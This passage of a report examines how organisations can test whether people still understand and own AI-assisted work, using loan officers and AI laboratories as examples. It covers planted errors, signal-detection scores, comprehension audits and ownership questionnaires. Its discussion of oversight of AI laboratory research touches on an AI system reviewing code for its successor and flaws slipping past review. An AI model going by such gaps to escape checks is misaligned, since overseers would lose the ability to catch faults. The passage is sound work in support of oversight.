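The few public remarks by staff are more worrying. An Anthropic employee, quoted in one of the company's reports, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code and that researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of AI-driven research. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had to ask a second copy of the company's model Astra to read what the first had produced, whereas people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

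These are three people's impressions, and people who feel in control of their work have less reason to post about it. Selsam was writing a personal statement about the risks of AI. The remarks show that some people at the laboratories feel they are losing track of the work, but not how many feel this way or whether their teams as a whole can still explain it.

In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, placed the company on the third step of his own scale of AI adoption and said it was "pushing toward 4". On the third step, people manage development only by exception. On the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step includes a check on whether anyone understands the result.

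### Compilers, libraries and tests

Programmers have never understood everything they rely on. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and developers routinely use libraries whose inner workings they don't know. Storey, like Tavantzis and colleagues, accepts that no single person understands a large system and that it is enough if the team's members together understand what they need to. On this view, AI-written code is one more layer that people can safely leave unread.

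The comparison holds best for a self-contained piece of code with a precisely defined job. If AI writes a function that sorts applications by date, a developer can check the results without reading the code, just as she would with a library. She could also replace the function without understanding it first.

The comparison between AI agents and compilers fails when the request leaves decisions open. Suppose a developer asks for a program that refuses applicants whose debt repayments exceed a third of their income, without saying whether she means income before or after tax. An AI agent will probably choose one and write code that works, and if she doesn't read the code, she may not know that there was a decision to make. With a compiler, she makes the decision herself even if she never reads the output, because her source code must already specify which figure to use.

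Libraries also have maintainers who understand them, and popular ones have thousands of other users who would notice a serious fault. An affordability calculation that AI wrote for one bank may have neither, so it could be what Naur called a dead program as soon as it is finished.

Tests can replace some reading, because they show whether the program gives the right answer in the cases they cover. But someone has to know the right answer. If the agent that assumed income before tax also writes the tests, it will probably build the same assumption into them, and every test will pass. Storey warns that a product can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing.

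Review by a separate AI system might catch such a mistake. Quality figures stayed steady at the company He and colleagues studied, which is some evidence that automated review can take on much of the work. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help. It found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. Wheeler, however, cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues of hundreds of thousands of AI-written changes. It found that AI tools removed more superficial flaws than they added, but added more bugs than they fixed and introduced security problems at nearly twice the rate they fixed them. According to Wheeler, catching these bugs and security problems requires an understanding of the program.

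Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. Human review has never met that standard either, so for ordinary software a fairer test would compare how many serious errors each misses. Their case is stronger for AI laboratories, where an AI system might review code that shapes its successor. A flaw in the trained model could be hard to remove and might go undetected.

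A capable AI agent could also make Naur's dead programs less of a problem. If it can read an abandoned program and change it correctly, the organisation may not need a person who holds the program's theory. The company's results are limited evidence of how far AI can do this. Developers who adopted AI submitted about 44 per cent more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only about 12 per cent more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Perhaps the older code depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, as Naur would have expected. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may suit AI tools better.

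## How can an organisation test understanding?

The software company that doubled its output could count pull requests, comments and corrections, but none of those counts showed whether anyone could explain the code. To find out, an organisation needs to test people without the AI's help. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call it a common mistake to assess people's understanding while an AI is still explaining things to them, because people need to be able to reason when the system is unavailable, slow or in dispute. If a loan officer reads the reasons for a refusal off her screen, her answer doesn't show whether she understands them.

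The four abilities that make up understanding also need different tests. An officer might predict the credit model's decisions very well and still miss its mistakes, so a good score on one test is weak evidence about the other abilities.

### Questions during a pause

Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, to measure the situation awareness of people running a system. The person being tested works in a simulator, which stops at a moment they can't predict. The screens go blank, and the person answers questions about what was going on. The researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's records from when it stopped.

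SAGAT suits bank staff who monitor by exception. The questions might be how many cases the system has flagged since nine o'clock, whether it is refusing more self-employed applicants than last week, and which queue will miss its deadline. SAGAT is less useful for an officer who works through one unrelated file after another, because she has no changing situation to track.

The bank would need a test copy of the dashboard and someone who knows the job well enough to write the questions. Officers who know the method can memorise the figures they expect to be asked for, so the timing and the questions have to vary. The blank screen makes SAGAT partly a memory test. An officer who can't recall the refusal rate may know where to look it up, and in an office she usually has time to.

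In a commentary in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Charles Billings argued that situation awareness is an abstraction and that nobody can measure an abstraction. But he accepted that researchers can measure what a person knows about particular features of a situation. An organisation can largely avoid his objection by reporting which questions people got wrong instead of a single score for awareness.

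Billings also used Richard Pew's distinction between the awareness people actually have, the most they could have with the information available, and perfect awareness. This distinction helps explain why someone gave a wrong answer. If the dashboard showed that a faulty data feed was lowering scores and the officer didn't know, the bank should look at her training or at how the dashboard presents the figures. If the dashboard didn't show it, training her wouldn't help, and the bank needs a better dashboard.

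### Predicting the decision on an altered file

The bank can test whether an officer can predict how a decision would change with the facts by altering one thing in an old application and asking her what the system would decide now. The applicant might have paid off a car loan, or have two years in the same job instead of five. Someone then runs the altered file through a copy of the system to get the answer. This test is easy to mark because nobody has to judge the quality of an explanation. Twenty files take an hour at three minutes each.

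If the system approves 80 per cent of applications, an officer who knows nothing about it can score about 80 per cent by always answering "approve". The bank can prevent this by choosing files so that half of them end in approval and half of the alterations reverse the original decision. An officer who guesses would then get about 10 of the 20 right, with a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more.

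Researchers use similar tests to study explanations of AI. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people saw a curve with colours marking the parts that most influenced an AI's classification, and predicted what that classification would be. They saw the AI's answer after each prediction during training but not during the test, so that they couldn't keep learning from feedback while being tested. Afterwards, they described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI was using. A bank could add the same question to its test to find out whether an officer who predicts well can also state the rule she is following.

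*Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested how well people understood explanations of an AI's output on credit applications. Participants saw explanations for two applicants, then answered questions about two new applicants. One question was whether a particular factor was the most important one for all applicants. This would identify a loan officer who has read that debt decided one case and assumes it decides every case. Participants rated how easy the explanation was to understand only after answering these questions. A bank should also keep such ratings separate from the test results, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand things.

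The main weakness of prediction tests is that an officer can learn to predict the system's mistakes without recognising them as mistakes. If the system counts closed credit cards as open, an experienced officer may correctly predict that it will refuse an applicant with three closed cards. The bank should therefore ask officers both what the system would decide on each file and what the right decision would be.

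### Explaining a past decision

A bank can test an officer's understanding by asking her to explain past decisions unaided, as a rejected applicant in effect does by asking for the reason. It can pick a few of her recent refusals at random, give her each file without the score or the drafted letter, and ask why the bank refused, what would have changed the decision and what in the file favoured approval. She should have the file because the test is meant to check whether she can reason about the case, not whether she remembers one of the 2,000 applicants she handled in a fortnight.

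Marking these answers takes more time than marking predictions. An assessor has to know the case and compare the officer's reasons with the factors that determined the decision, because people are good at inventing plausible reasons afterwards. An officer might blame a refusal on a missed payment that had no influence on the score. If two assessors mark each answer separately, and the officer and each assessor need ten minutes per decision, six decisions take one hour of the officer's time and two hours of assessors' time in total.

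Officers can also learn stock phrases that fit many refusals, such as "debt too high relative to income". Lin and colleagues expect answers to become formulaic wherever an employer rewards speed above everything else. Follow-up questions make it harder to rely on stock phrases. An officer who says the debt was too high should be able to say roughly how much lower it needed to be for approval. This test also favours fluent speakers, so the bank shouldn't rely on it alone.

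### Working without the system

The most direct way for the bank to test whether officers could carry on without the program is to give them files with known answers but no score, then compare their decisions with those answers. Lin and colleagues recommend regular drills of this kind because they think the ability to oversee a system fades without use.

Files with known answers can be hard to find, because past outcomes can't show which refusals were wrong. The bank could have three experienced underwriters decide each file independently and keep only the files they agree on, but this leaves out the difficult cases. Using the credit model's own decisions as the answers would only measure how well officers imitate the model.

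This test also takes the most time. If deciding a file by hand takes half an hour, an officer gets through 16 in a day instead of 200. One day of this every three months takes about 1.6 per cent of her working time. Managers can make the results look better by announcing the date in advance or choosing who takes part, so the bank should pick both at random.

To find out whether officers are losing the ability, the bank also needs a result from before it introduced the program, as the Polish endoscopy study shows.

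Not every reviewer needs to pass. Lin and colleagues argue that overseeing a task requires less skill than doing it. They say a doctor who supervises a diagnostic system doesn't have to be able to make every diagnosis alone, but must be able to list possible diseases, notice contradictions and recognise when to call for help. A bank that would stop lending if its system broke down can reasonably require less of its loan officers than one that has promised an answer within the hour.

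### Planted errors

None of these tests shows whether a reviewer catches mistakes during ordinary work. To measure that, the organisation can plant errors among the real cases. Airport security has done this for years, using software called threat image projection. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, she sees a message that it was fictitious, and if she lets the bag through, the message shows what she missed. Over time, the airport builds a record of each screener's catches and misses.

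A bank could test its loan officers by copying real applications, changing the identifying details and introducing a mistake, such as a closed credit card that the system counts as open. Its software must stop these files before they lead to a letter or a loan. Each file needs a clear right answer, and the mix of mistakes must resemble the errors that really occur. If every planted mistake involves a credit card, officers will learn to check credit cards. They may also recognise planted files from odd details, such as an employer that doesn't exist, and tell their colleagues what to look for.

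Suppose an officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Her catch rate is 70 per cent, but 20 errors are few, and she might have done better or worse with another 20. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval. One standard way to calculate it, Wilson's method, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of errors *n* and *z* = 1.96:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

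If the officer catches 14 of 20 errors (*p* = 0.7, *n* = 20), the interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, so she may be missing half the errors or only one in seven. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60 and 78 per cent.

Planting more errors would give the bank a faster answer, but probably a less accurate one. With the better system in the earlier example, an officer meets about one real error a day among her 200 files. Planting one error a day would double that, and it would take a month to plant 20. Planting five a day would make errors six times as common as usual, and an officer who keeps finding errors will probably look harder for the next one. Her catch rate would then overestimate how well she does when errors are rare. It is safer to plant errors slowly and combine the results of the whole desk, though the bank will then learn more about the desk than about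 any one officer.

A missed error also doesn't show why the officer missed it. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the person notices it and interprets it correctly. After a miss, the bank can check whether the file showed that the card was closed, and ask the officer whether she saw this and how she interpreted it. Only an officer who saw it and drew the wrong conclusion has clearly shown a lack of understanding.

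### Counting false alarms

Someone who rejected 70 per cent of all files at random would also catch about 14 of 20 planted errors. The bank therefore has to count false alarms too, which are correct decisions that the reviewer rejects. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person tries to tell signs of trouble from ordinary variation.

Researchers combine the two rates in a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

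d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here, *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 97.5 per cent becomes 1.96. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell right decisions from wrong ones. In this invented example, two officers have the same catch rate but very different ability.

| | Planted errors caught | Correct decisions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
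| First officer | 14 of 20 | 5 of 200 | 2.5 |
| Second officer | 14 of 20 | 80 of 200 | 0.8 |
| Rejecting 70% of files at random | 14 of 20 | 140 of 200 | 0 |

Even the first officer could do more harm than good. If the system gets 50 of 10,000 decisions wrong, she would correct 35 of them, but at her false alarm rate of 2.5 per cent she would also reject about 249 correct decisions. If her rejections were final and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, she would improve the results only by keeping false alarms below:

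catch rate × system error rate ÷ (1 − system error rate) = 0.7 × 0.005 ÷ 0.995 = 0.35%

This is about one correct decision in 284. Hardly any reviewer could be that accurate, so when errors are this rare and a reviewer rejects a decision, the bank should check the file again before settling the case. The second check also lets the bank count false alarms without planting any correct files.

### Why override rates and review times mislead

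The software already records how often officers override the system, but this rate can't replace planted errors because it doesn't show whether the decisions they overturned were wrong. In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. One group of officers overturns 160 of the wrong decisions and 40 correct ones. Another overturns 200 decisions at random, about 4 of them wrong and 196 correct. Both groups have an override rate of 2 per cent.

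Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. It may fall because the system has improved or because officers have stopped looking. If managers set a target for it, officers can meet the target by overturning a few borderline cases each week. The rate is most useful at the extremes. A team that hasn't overturned anything in 10,000 decisions either has an almost perfect system or isn't reviewing the decisions.

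Review times are similarly limited as evidence. A very short time can rule out a proper review, as with the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, but a long time doesn't show that an officer examined the file. She may have left it open while she answered the telephone, or waited before clicking because she knew someone was timing her. A fairly short review may also be sound, since an expert may spot a wrong income figure in ten seconds.

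### How much understanding is enough?

A test score is of little use until the organisation decides what score a reviewer needs. Lin and colleagues propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the lowest level of understanding at which a person in a given role can still check more than whether an output looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a case should go no further without someone else's help. They argue that a person below this level is no longer overseeing decisions, even if they still approve them.

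They also argue that strength in one of these capacities can't make up for weakness in another. If they are right, an organisation should set a separate pass mark for each test instead of averaging the scores. An officer who explains 95 per cent of refusals correctly but catches 25 per cent of errors would average 60 per cent, even though she misses most errors.

The paper gives examples of suitable tests for software, health care and education, such as diagnosing a planted bug or reviewing a patient's chart that contains planted errors. But it doesn't set the threshold at any number, and it is a position paper with no experiment of its own. An organisation can sometimes work out a number from the harm it is willing to accept:

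required catch rate = 1 − (wrong decisions it will accept ÷ wrong decisions the system makes)

If a bank's system makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and the bank will accept 20, its reviewers must catch at least 30 of the 50, or 60 per cent. The officer who caught 14 of 20 scored 70 per cent, but her interval starts at 48 per cent, so her score isn't enough to show that she meets the standard. She would have needed to catch 17 of 20, for which the interval starts at 64 per cent.

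Lin and colleagues believe that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, rather than decline steadily, once understanding falls below the threshold. This would make regular testing urgent, because an organisation would get little warning. But they offer no measurements to support their view, and a reviewer's catch rate could just as well fall by a few points each year. In that case the threshold would be a reasonable cutoff on a gradual scale, like the pass mark in a driving test.

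When people fall below the threshold, the paper suggests changing how they work with the system, narrowing their role, adding a second reviewer, or moving responsibility to someone who can exercise it. The last option matters for the officer because if the bank finds that she can't check the scores but leaves her name on the refusals, it has documented that she is a moral crumple zone.

### Putting understanding in writing

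Tests of officers don't cover the people who decide whether the bank should use the credit model. For such decisions, Bloomfield proposes two documents, which build on Elgin's account of understanding. An Understanding Basis is a structured argument that the people involved understand enough for a specific decision. It sets out the evidence, the assumptions, the simplifications in any models, how confident people are, and what would show that they were wrong. In a Personal Understanding Statement, one participant explains what she understands, which doubts remain, and why her understanding is enough for her part in the decision.

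Before approving a new version of the credit model, a bank's head of lending might write that she understands how it treats irregular income, that the evidence comes from years without a recession, and that she would withdraw it if defaults among new borrowers passed a certain level. Colleagues could then challenge each point, which they couldn't do if she had only signed a form.

The obvious way to cheat is to have an AI write the statement. Bloomfield suggests several tests of whether the people responsible for the documents understand them. Reviewers could be given plausible but logically flawed output from an automated tool, asked to turn a formal argument into a coherent story, or asked to defend the Understanding Basis after losing access to the tool. He has reported no trial of the documents, so it is unclear whether they would improve people's understanding or just add paperwork.

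### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for the leading AI laboratories. Outside auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, instead of asking them for written statements, and could stop the research if those people didn't understand it.

The auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the laboratory trains a model. It may consist of hundreds of code changes, most of them written by AI, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as a sharp rise in code with few review comments. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at such short notice that the team can't learn the material in time.

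The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They also have to disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what people understood when they approved it. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer. The required depth depends on the topic:

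- **Deep understanding:** how the team designed the work, how the code behaves, and why the team made its decisions.
- **Familiarity:** the main findings and the analysis of the results.
- **Limited understanding:** what goes on inside the AI model and why it behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully explain this.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, he replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win. Nobody knows whether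 this has ever happened, and the team fails. All the routine figures had looked good, including a review for every code change.

In the other case, an engineer admits that he never found out why one test gave a strange result. He can list three possible causes and describe what he did about them, but he concedes a flaw in his reasoning when the auditors press him. His team passes because the audit tests whether people understand their work. The auditors give advice about poor scientific judgement rather than fail a team for it.

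| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could answer on every aspect examined | None, though the auditors may recommend improvements |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important part, or one left by a colleague's departure | A deadline for closing the gap, then a follow-up meeting about it |
| Failure | A serious gap in an important part, or a pattern of gaps | The laboratory can't release anything that depends on the work until the team closes the gap |
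| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't take place in time | The same restrictions, until the meeting happens |

A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw the affected releases. A failure would not lead to disciplinary action against individuals or count against them in performance reviews. The team could request corrections to a draft of the report and then appeal to a review board. The board would rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second one. The restrictions would stay in force during the appeal.

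Even with no penalty for individuals, people would have a strong reason to cram, because a failure could hold up a release that their colleagues and managers are waiting for. Short notice and follow-up questions make cramming harder. Auditors would also find it difficult to establish what somebody understood weeks earlier. They can look for notes and decision records from the time, but an AI can write those too. Otherwise, they have to rely on people being honest about what they learned later. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may also be reluctant to fail it, a risk that Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge.

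### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can examine only a small share of the work, so they need to know how many audits it takes to discover a widespread problem. If they choose contributions at random and each has the same chance of failing, independently of the others, the number they need is:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm, and confidence is the chance of finding at least one failure. If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99 per cent chance of finding one that does, the formula gives ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75), which is 16.01 and rounds up to 17 audits. The chance that all 17 contributions would pass is 0.75¹⁷, or 0.75 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is 99.25 per cent. With 16 audits, that chance is 98.998 per cent, just below the target.

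The same formula produces all the figures that Bodkin and colleagues publish.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed one in five, a true failure rate of 25 per cent would look like 20 per cent, and they would need 21 audits instead of 17. Even if 17 contributions in a row passed, up to about 16 per cent of all contributions could still fail, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

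Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed scheme has not been tried in practice. They suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits at a leading laboratory, which would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. A laboratory that ran 17 audits every quarter would need about one and a half full-time auditors, which is little for a large AI company but a lot for a small bank.

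One aim of the pilot is for two auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90 per cent of topics. Such agreement would be weak evidence that the grades mean anything. If each auditor passed 95 per cent of topics at random, they would agree about 90 per cent of the time. The pilot would need a statistic that allows for agreement by chance.

Bodkin and colleagues also admit that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits missed problems. To help tell which, the organisation could include a few people who had spent one evening studying a contribution they hadn't worked on, without telling the auditors who they were. If those people passed, the audit would be too easy to cram for.

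### Examinations for nuclear operators and pilots

Some industries have long required people to show that they understand the machines they supervise. In the United States, anyone who operates a commercial nuclear reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, in which examiners question them about the plant and watch them deal with faults in a simulator. To keep the licence, operators take a new operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. For pilots, an examiner questions the candidate on the ground and then watches her fly, following published standards for knowledge, risk management and skill. Airline pilots also take regular checks in a simulator.

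Bodkin and colleagues cite both systems as precedents. The systems combine several methods a bank might use, since the oral questions test people's ability to explain and the simulated faults work like planted errors. Anyone who fails can't do the job until they pass. Both systems show that an industry can test understanding routinely and repeat the tests for as long as people do the work. It is much harder to tell how many accidents the examinations prevent, because no country leaves some reactor operators unexamined for comparison.

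The precedents fit AI imperfectly. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these examinations cover machines that engineers built on well-understood principles, whereas nobody can fully explain how the most advanced AI models produce their output. A simple credit model that adds up points for income, debts and payment history is closer to the reactor, and a bank could set a fair examination on it. But a reactor changes little between examinations, while a supplier may update a credit model every few months. The bank would have to rewrite its questions each time, and an officer's pass would count only for the version she had studied.

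## How can ownership be measured and read beside output quality?

A loan officer who passes every test of understanding may still not regard her refusals as her own or be ready to answer for them. Organisational psychologists have used questionnaires to measure feelings of ownership for more than twenty years, but mostly people's feelings of ownership towards their employers. A bank that wants to measure ownership of decisions has to adapt those questionnaires.

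### Questionnaires about ownership

On one widely used scale, people rate how far they agree with seven statements, including "This is MY organization" and "I sense that this organization is OUR company". *Linking Empowering Leadership and Organizational Citizenship Behavior Toward Environment* used a shorter version, in which people are first asked to think of their home and the feelings that go with the words "THIS IS MY HOUSE!"

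Van Dyne and Pierce's *Psychological ownership and feelings of possession* found that employees who felt more ownership of their organisation did more to help beyond their formal duties, according to both colleagues and supervisors. This held after allowing for job satisfaction and commitment. But ownership did not improve predictions of how well people performed, so a bank shouldn't expect ownership ratings to show how accurate its officers are.

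Avey, Avolio and colleagues (2009), in *Psychological Ownership*, developed a 16-item questionnaire that divides ownership into five parts. Four are positive: confidence in one's ability, accountability, belonging and identity. Accountability is closest to ownership of a decision, because it includes expecting to have to justify oneself to others. The fifth part, territoriality, is a defensive wish to keep others away from what one considers one's own. An officer who resented any colleague checking her refusals would be showing territoriality.

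*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) introduced a questionnaire that measures people's sense of control instead. Its 13 statements include "I am in full control of what I do" and "The decision whether and when to act is within my hands". Seven express a lack of control, such as "Nothing I do is actually voluntary". All 13 concern people's lives in general, so an officer's answers could show a strong sense of control even if she feels that the computer decides her cases. Scores were fairly stable over two months, which helps in studying lasting beliefs but makes it harder to detect how a new program has affected someone's work. The Turkish version, presented in *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)* (Çakmak, Uygun and colleagues, 2026), also measures these general beliefs.

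| Questionnaire | Example of what people rate | Reliability | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-item ownership scale | "This is MY organization" | 0.87 in one later study | Employer |
| Accountability part of the 16-item questionnaire | Expecting to have to justify oneself | 0.81 and 0.86 | Work |
| Sense of Agency Scale | "I am in full control of what I do" | 0.75 to 0.80 | Life in general |
| Four ownership items adapted for students | Ownership of the code they submitted | 0.94 | A piece of work done with or without AI |

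The 0.87 comes from *Tit for Tat*, a study of abusive supervision. Reliability here means how consistently people answer the items in a scale. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items whose answers vary equally and have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

alpha = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With four items, an alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.80. The items are nearly interchangeable, so a bank could ask fewer of them. But a high alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests, since four questions about an officer's mood could be just as consistent.

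The four items come from *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), in which 55 students wrote code with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. ChatGPT users averaged 2.9 out of 5 for ownership and called 45 per cent of the code their own, compared with 4.3 and 81 per cent for web search users. The two groups clearly answered differently, but the difference may partly reflect how much of the code people had written themselves.

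The ChatGPT users' answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Fifteen of the 29 pasted the task into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT for checking or debugging. A team's average could likewise hide very different attitudes among officers, so a bank should report the spread too.

### Asking about a particular decision

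The questions closest to what a bank needs come from *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), which studied people using AI to prepare for a negotiation. Three questions covered whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for its content, and whether it reflected their own reasoning. Three more covered control, including whether they could choose which suggestions to use, revise or ignore.

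A bank could show officers a few of their recent decisions, picked at random, and ask them to rate three statements from 1 to 7:

- This decision reflects my own reasoning.
- I feel responsible for this decision.
- I would be ready to justify this decision to the applicant.

An ownership questionnaire should include a separate question about whether the officer could have changed the decision. If she had no power to change it, a low ownership rating may accurately describe her job. Questions about blame should also be separate. Nyilasy and colleagues had people use sliders to indicate which member of a loan team was most responsible for a bad outcome and who should take most of the punishment. The answers show how people distribute blame, not whether anyone regards the decision as their own.

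None of these questionnaires has been validated for automated decisions. *The New Social Image* (2026) adapted the questionnaire by Avey and colleagues to videos of AI at work and reported an alpha of 0.89, but participants only imagined themselves in the situations. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) validated two scales with 409 people. One of them covers a person's own contribution, but both measure how well a person and an AI system cooperate.

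To validate the three statements above, researchers would have to show that ratings fall when officers lose their say in decisions, and that officers with high ratings are more willing to answer for the decisions. Until then, a bank can compare its ratings over time, but it can't say what rating is high enough.

### What people do with their decisions

An officer may tick "I feel responsible" because she knows it's the expected answer, so the bank should also look at what she does, such as whether she gives her own reasons. It can ask her to write a sentence about the file before she sees the program's explanation, since afterwards she may just rephrase it. An assessor can then check whether she used facts from the file.

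The bank can also have a colleague challenge some of the officer's decisions, including a few known to be wrong. An officer who owns a decision should be willing to reopen the file, defend the decision if it was right and change it if it was wrong. Defending every decision may be a sign of territoriality, while replying "that's what the score said" suggests she regards the decision as the program's. Telling good decisions from bad also takes understanding, so the assessor should record how she responds separately from whether she reaches the right answer.

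A third sign of ownership is whether she follows up on the outcome, for example by checking whether a borrower she approved is keeping up with repayments. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of personal goals that AI had written for them, and that ownership predicted whether they later acted on a goal. This supports using follow-up as a sign, although people have more reason to pursue their own goals than to track a stranger's loan. An officer with 200 files a day may also care about the outcomes but have no time to check them.

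Willingness to admit using AI is a poor sign of ownership. In an exploratory survey, *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), some people who were proud of their work still hid the AI's part in it because they feared others would think they had done nothing.

### Why ownership can't stand in for understanding

Wei and colleagues asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that didn't. Only 42 per cent said they could definitely have done the first task without AI, compared with 63 per cent for the second. Two respondents who couldn't draw felt great ownership of illustrated books they had made with AI. The tasks that didn't feel like people's own were often routine emails and formatting that they could easily have done themselves.

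The survey had only 64 usable responses, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, and respondents chose which tasks to describe. It shows that people can feel ownership of work they could not do alone, but it can't show that depending on AI increases ownership. Respondents also felt no ownership of work they didn't understand. One programmer said of some code, "I don't even feel responsible for it". Not understanding work can therefore lower people's sense of ownership, but a strong sense of ownership isn't evidence that they understand the work.

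Good results make ownership and control even less reliable signs of understanding. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot to a target that changed colour unpredictably. They succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue. They steered almost the same way in both cases, but reported more control after a success. Hidden help can have a similar effect, as in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), where a computer ignored people's wrong commands.

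An officer whose program rarely makes a mistake gets the same kind of encouragement. Her approvals turn out well, so she may come to feel in control of decisions she could not explain or correct.

### Two teams with the same accuracy

In an invented example, a bank has a mortgage team and a car loan team, each with 20 officers and its own program. An independent check finds that both teams' final decisions are 99.6 per cent correct. The bank also plants errors, tests each officer without the program and asks them about ownership. Neither team overturns correct decisions.

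| | Mortgage team | Car loan team |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that are correct | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Program's errors per 10,000 decisions | 200 | 50 |
| Planted errors caught | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Average score on the unaided test | 85% | 60% |
| Average ownership rating, from 1 to 7 | 2.8 | 6.4 |

The car loan team depends much more on its program than the mortgage team does, but a manager who saw only accuracy and ownership would worry about the mortgage team. If the bank swapped the programs and the catch rates stayed the same, the mortgage team would let through 10 errors in 10,000 and be 99.9 per cent accurate, while the car loan team would let through 160 and fall to 98.4 per cent.

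The ratings don't show why the two groups feel differently, so the bank would have to ask the officers. Perhaps the car loan officers feel in control because they rarely hear about a mistake, while the mortgage officers correct errors all day but need a supervisor's signature for each correction.

The right response depends on both understanding and ownership:

| Understanding | Ownership | Likely situation | Response |
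|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Reviewers can check decisions and will answer for them | Keep the arrangement and go on testing |
| High | Low | Capable reviewers feel that the decisions belong to someone else | Give them a real say, or move responsibility to whoever has it |
| Low | High | Reviewers vouch for decisions they can't check | Show them their results, train them, and add a second reviewer until they pass |
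| Low | Low | Reviewers add a signature and little else | Treat the decisions as fully automated and redesign the job |

The car loan team's position is easy to miss, because confident officers reassure both managers and applicants. The bank shouldn't try to make the officers feel less responsible. Officers who care about their decisions may be more willing to learn once they see how many errors they have missed. But the bank should first find out why they missed those errors, since training won't help officers who never looked at the files.

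The mortgage officers don't need more training in assessing loans. Their low sense of ownership hasn't stopped them from catching errors, and there is little evidence that it will. But it is unfair to hold them responsible for decisions they don't control, and they may leave. In Avey and colleagues' sample of 316 working adults, people with a stronger sense of ownership were more likely to intend to stay with their employer (a correlation of 0.50). This is only weak evidence about the officers, because the study measured ownership of work and organisation rather than of single decisions, and people reported both their own sense of ownership and their own intention to stay. If the officers did leave, the bank would lose the people who can correct its worse program.

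### Setting a baseline

No organisation appears to have published figures for the accuracy, understanding and ownership of its automated decisions side by side. The closest examples, such as airports' records of how many planted weapons their screeners catch, cover only one of the three. A bank therefore has no outside figures to compare itself with and needs to collect its own before it introduces the program.

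Officers can take the unaided test and rate their ownership while they still decide every case themselves. To measure a catch rate before the launch, the bank can run the new program on old files and ask officers to check its output. It should take every measurement at least twice before then, because one unusually good result would make later scores look like a decline. Later tests need new files of similar difficulty, or officers may remember the answers.

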